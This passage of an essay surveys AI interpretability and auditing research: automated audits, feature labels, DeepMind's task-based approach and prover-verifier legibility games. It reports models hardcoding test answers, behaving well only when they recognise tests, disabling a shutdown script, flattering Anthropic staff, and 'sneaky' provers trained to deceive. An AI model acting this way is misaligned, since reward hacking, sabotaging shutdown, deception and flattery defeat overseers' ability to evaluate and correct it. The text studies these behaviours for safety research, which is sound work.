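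Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could reveal the relevant evidence without helping the investigator. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the program. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, models under the honesty tool often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

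### Five labels and a simulated researcher

Guo and colleagues measured this gap in a simpler audit, using the same three values they used for the chest X-rays. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor saw a prompt and one model's continuation of it, and had to say whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments. In some conditions the auditor also saw labels for the most important of an autoencoder's 8,192 features.

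Seeing one or two labels did not change the auditor's accuracy on average. Three labels raised it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4 (95 per cent interval 3 to 5). An ideal reasoner would have got almost all the available gain from the first three labels, so the fourth and fifth contained little new information. Yet the auditor's gain doubled when it saw them, perhaps because the repetition made the pattern easier to notice. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor was not using all the information it had and might benefit from training.

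The auditor, however, was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which the researchers used to simulate a person. The same model had also written the labels, and its own wording may have helped it more than it would help a human researcher. The instructions were longer in the conditions with labels, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because the condition with a single label also had the longer instructions and showed no gain. No condition used labels from randomly chosen features. This is a more serious omission because an explanation can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content, as the random heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment showed.

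### Useful now, or understood first?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now largely judges its work by success on tasks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then chooses a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and would show progress on that problem.

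They illustrate the need for such tasks with their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of their 2024. They had judged their autoencoders by how closely the sum of features matched the activations and how few features it needed. Both measures improved, but the team couldn't tell how much this mattered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They say they learned far more from tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommends other methods when researchers already know what they want to study.

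Their favourite success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before its release. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of cases. This was because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When a team at Anthropic altered the model's activations by subtracting a pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This was very useful, but it would have worked even if nobody could say how the model recognises tests. A tool that looks inside a network can therefore improve a team's results without explaining much.

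The DeepMind team also recommends trying simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over shutting down. Once they stated in the prompt that shutting down came first, the model always complied.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to adopt a similar standard. They call research actionable if its insights inform decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They rate it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well that action has been tested. They also want researchers to compare their tools with ordinary methods, such as better prompts or further training, and not only with each other. The autoencoder's result on the model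 sceptical of AI laws shows why that comparison matters.

Taken literally, their definition excludes some good explanations. Suppose an audit correctly finds that a suspicious output was harmless, and the company releases the model as planned. The audit didn't change the company's decision, but the company now has a much better reason for it.

The opposing argument is that basic understanding helps with tasks that nobody can name yet. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, replied to the DeepMind team at a workshop in December 2025 with the story of Venetian glassmaking. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) compares the state of the field with a transformation of the Murano glassworks in the 17th century. Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument as being that researchers should follow their curiosity because they can't yet tell which techniques will prove useful.

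Some examples support him. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), mentions induction heads, parts of a network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Their discovery led to better designs for a different family of language models. But such examples don't show how often research driven by curiosity produces nothing useful. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas, and seldom say the papers changed how they train, design or test models.

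Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives a different reason in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it works can't tell when the program will break again, but someone who understands the fix may foresee the problem. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so he thinks knowing why a method works is more likely to remain useful than the method itself. His argument resembles Páez's objection to trusting a model on its past record. A proxy task on today's models could miss the value of this knowledge, just as a trial on films from one scanner could miss the value of understanding the classifier.

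Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and say that some of the field should pursue it. But they think too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. Their rule is to explore freely for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task on which the findings make a difference.

Much of this dispute is about how researchers should spend their time, and the two sides are closer on what counts as an explanation. The DeepMind team values tasks because they stop researchers from fooling themselves, so it treats success on a task as evidence of understanding. It also accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting how a model will respond to a new prompt. Gao wants measurable tests too, and reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest ones available.

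### When the reader is also a machine

The 58 per cent success rate in the 2026 benchmark measures the combined performance of language models, with no people involved. One model discards incoherent features, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates the rest, and another model marks its guesses.

Researchers can also check feature labels without involving people. In one test that Gao describes, they use a feature's label to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and check whether the network works as well as before. If it does, the label is accurate. But a long and technical label might pass this test and still mean nothing to most people. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on a personal blog, points out that models that describe activations in words can hallucinate the thoughts they are supposed to report.

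*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes statistical models designed for AI agents to read. Their design adapts properties that help human readers, such as using few terms and adding up separate effects, to suit language models. Models that scored higher on tests of whether an AI could interpret them also tended to help AI agents do better on later tasks. The researchers say it is unclear how well these tests measure whether a person could interpret the same models.

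The best evidence that an AI reader can stand in for a human one comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now long out of date. They measured legibility, meaning how easy a solution is to check, by how accurately people could judge solutions to school maths problems in 45 seconds each.

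When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it got better at the problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the solutions it had written before training. The researchers then tried a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
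2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again, with the prover's new solutions among its examples, and the next round begins.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the untrained model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They were surprised that training against a small AI made solutions easier for people to check.

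The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the solutions had poor legibility when the verifier was as large as the prover, although better settings might have changed both results. The most capable AI available may therefore be a poor stand-in for human readers, because it may accept text that people can't follow.

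Kirchner and colleagues set a stricter standard than persuasion. A prover is legible only if the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects the incorrect ones that a similar, "sneaky" prover wrote to fool the verifier. A placebo would fail this test because it would be equally convincing for right and wrong answers. But the game also trains the sneaky prover to deceive well. People became worse at spotting its mistakes as training went on, although the researchers say this part of the study may have been flawed.

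They distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets someone check the answer, whether or not the model arrived at it that way. An explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, including any mistakes. They consider correctness more important than understanding in high-stakes settings, which is reasonable when people can check the answer. A claim about a hidden objective is different because the auditor wants to know the model's actual reasoning.

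### A model that explains itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model should help people understand it. Over several turns of conversation, it would infer what the user knows and where she is confused, and choose its explanations accordingly, so that she gradually understands the model better. For example, they imagine a chess program that identifies which ideas a grandmaster already understands, then sets puzzles that lead to an idea no human has used.

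An explanation given through conversation depends on the user more than a heatmap does, since two users would have different conversations. It is also hard to measure. Each person's replies help produce the explanation, so researchers can't show everyone the same one and compare the results. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to play the user to some extent, but say that results on a final task, such as whether developers found faults faster, remain critical.

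They also value human understanding for its own sake, so that people don't fall further and further behind the systems they use. Neel Nanda co-wrote both this proposal and the DeepMind team's case for judging research by tasks, so he seems to consider the two positions compatible.

The obvious weakness is that the model being examined also provides the explanation. A model that keeps track of what its user believes could use this to persuade her, especially if its developers had trained it on human approval. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be wrong for models that deliberately deceive, and prefer direct inspection of the network when much is at stake. They also suggest combining the two, though this is so far only a proposal. A researcher could question the model while changing its internal signals, and look for contradictions between its answers and what the changes reveal.

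### Does the understanding reach a person?

On the relational view, a tool that only an AI can use makes a model explainable to that AI. The AI auditor can then explain the model to people, as a doctor does for a patient who can't read a heatmap. The model becomes explainable to them in whatever respect the auditor describes, as long as the description is true and they can understand it. If the auditor reports only that the model failed, it hasn't given them an explanation. The company could still sensibly withhold the model because of that report. On the performance view, the model would then count as more explainable, although no person had learned anything about how it works.

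People will probably have to delegate some of the work. According to a comment under Gao's post, nobody could answer every question about a large AI system without relying on another system, because AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The important question then is which of an auditor's findings people can check themselves.

Some findings are easy to check. For the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, the investigator's most useful tool was having the model write the user's next message. The users the model invented claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how it treated people from different companies. Once the investigator has reported the behaviour, anyone can check it without understanding the tool or trusting the investigator. They can send the model the same piece of work twice, mention Anthropic in only one of the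 messages and compare the replies.

A report that a model has no hidden behaviour can't be checked this way. With the best tool in the benchmark, the investigator missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of runs, even with ten guesses. For the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.
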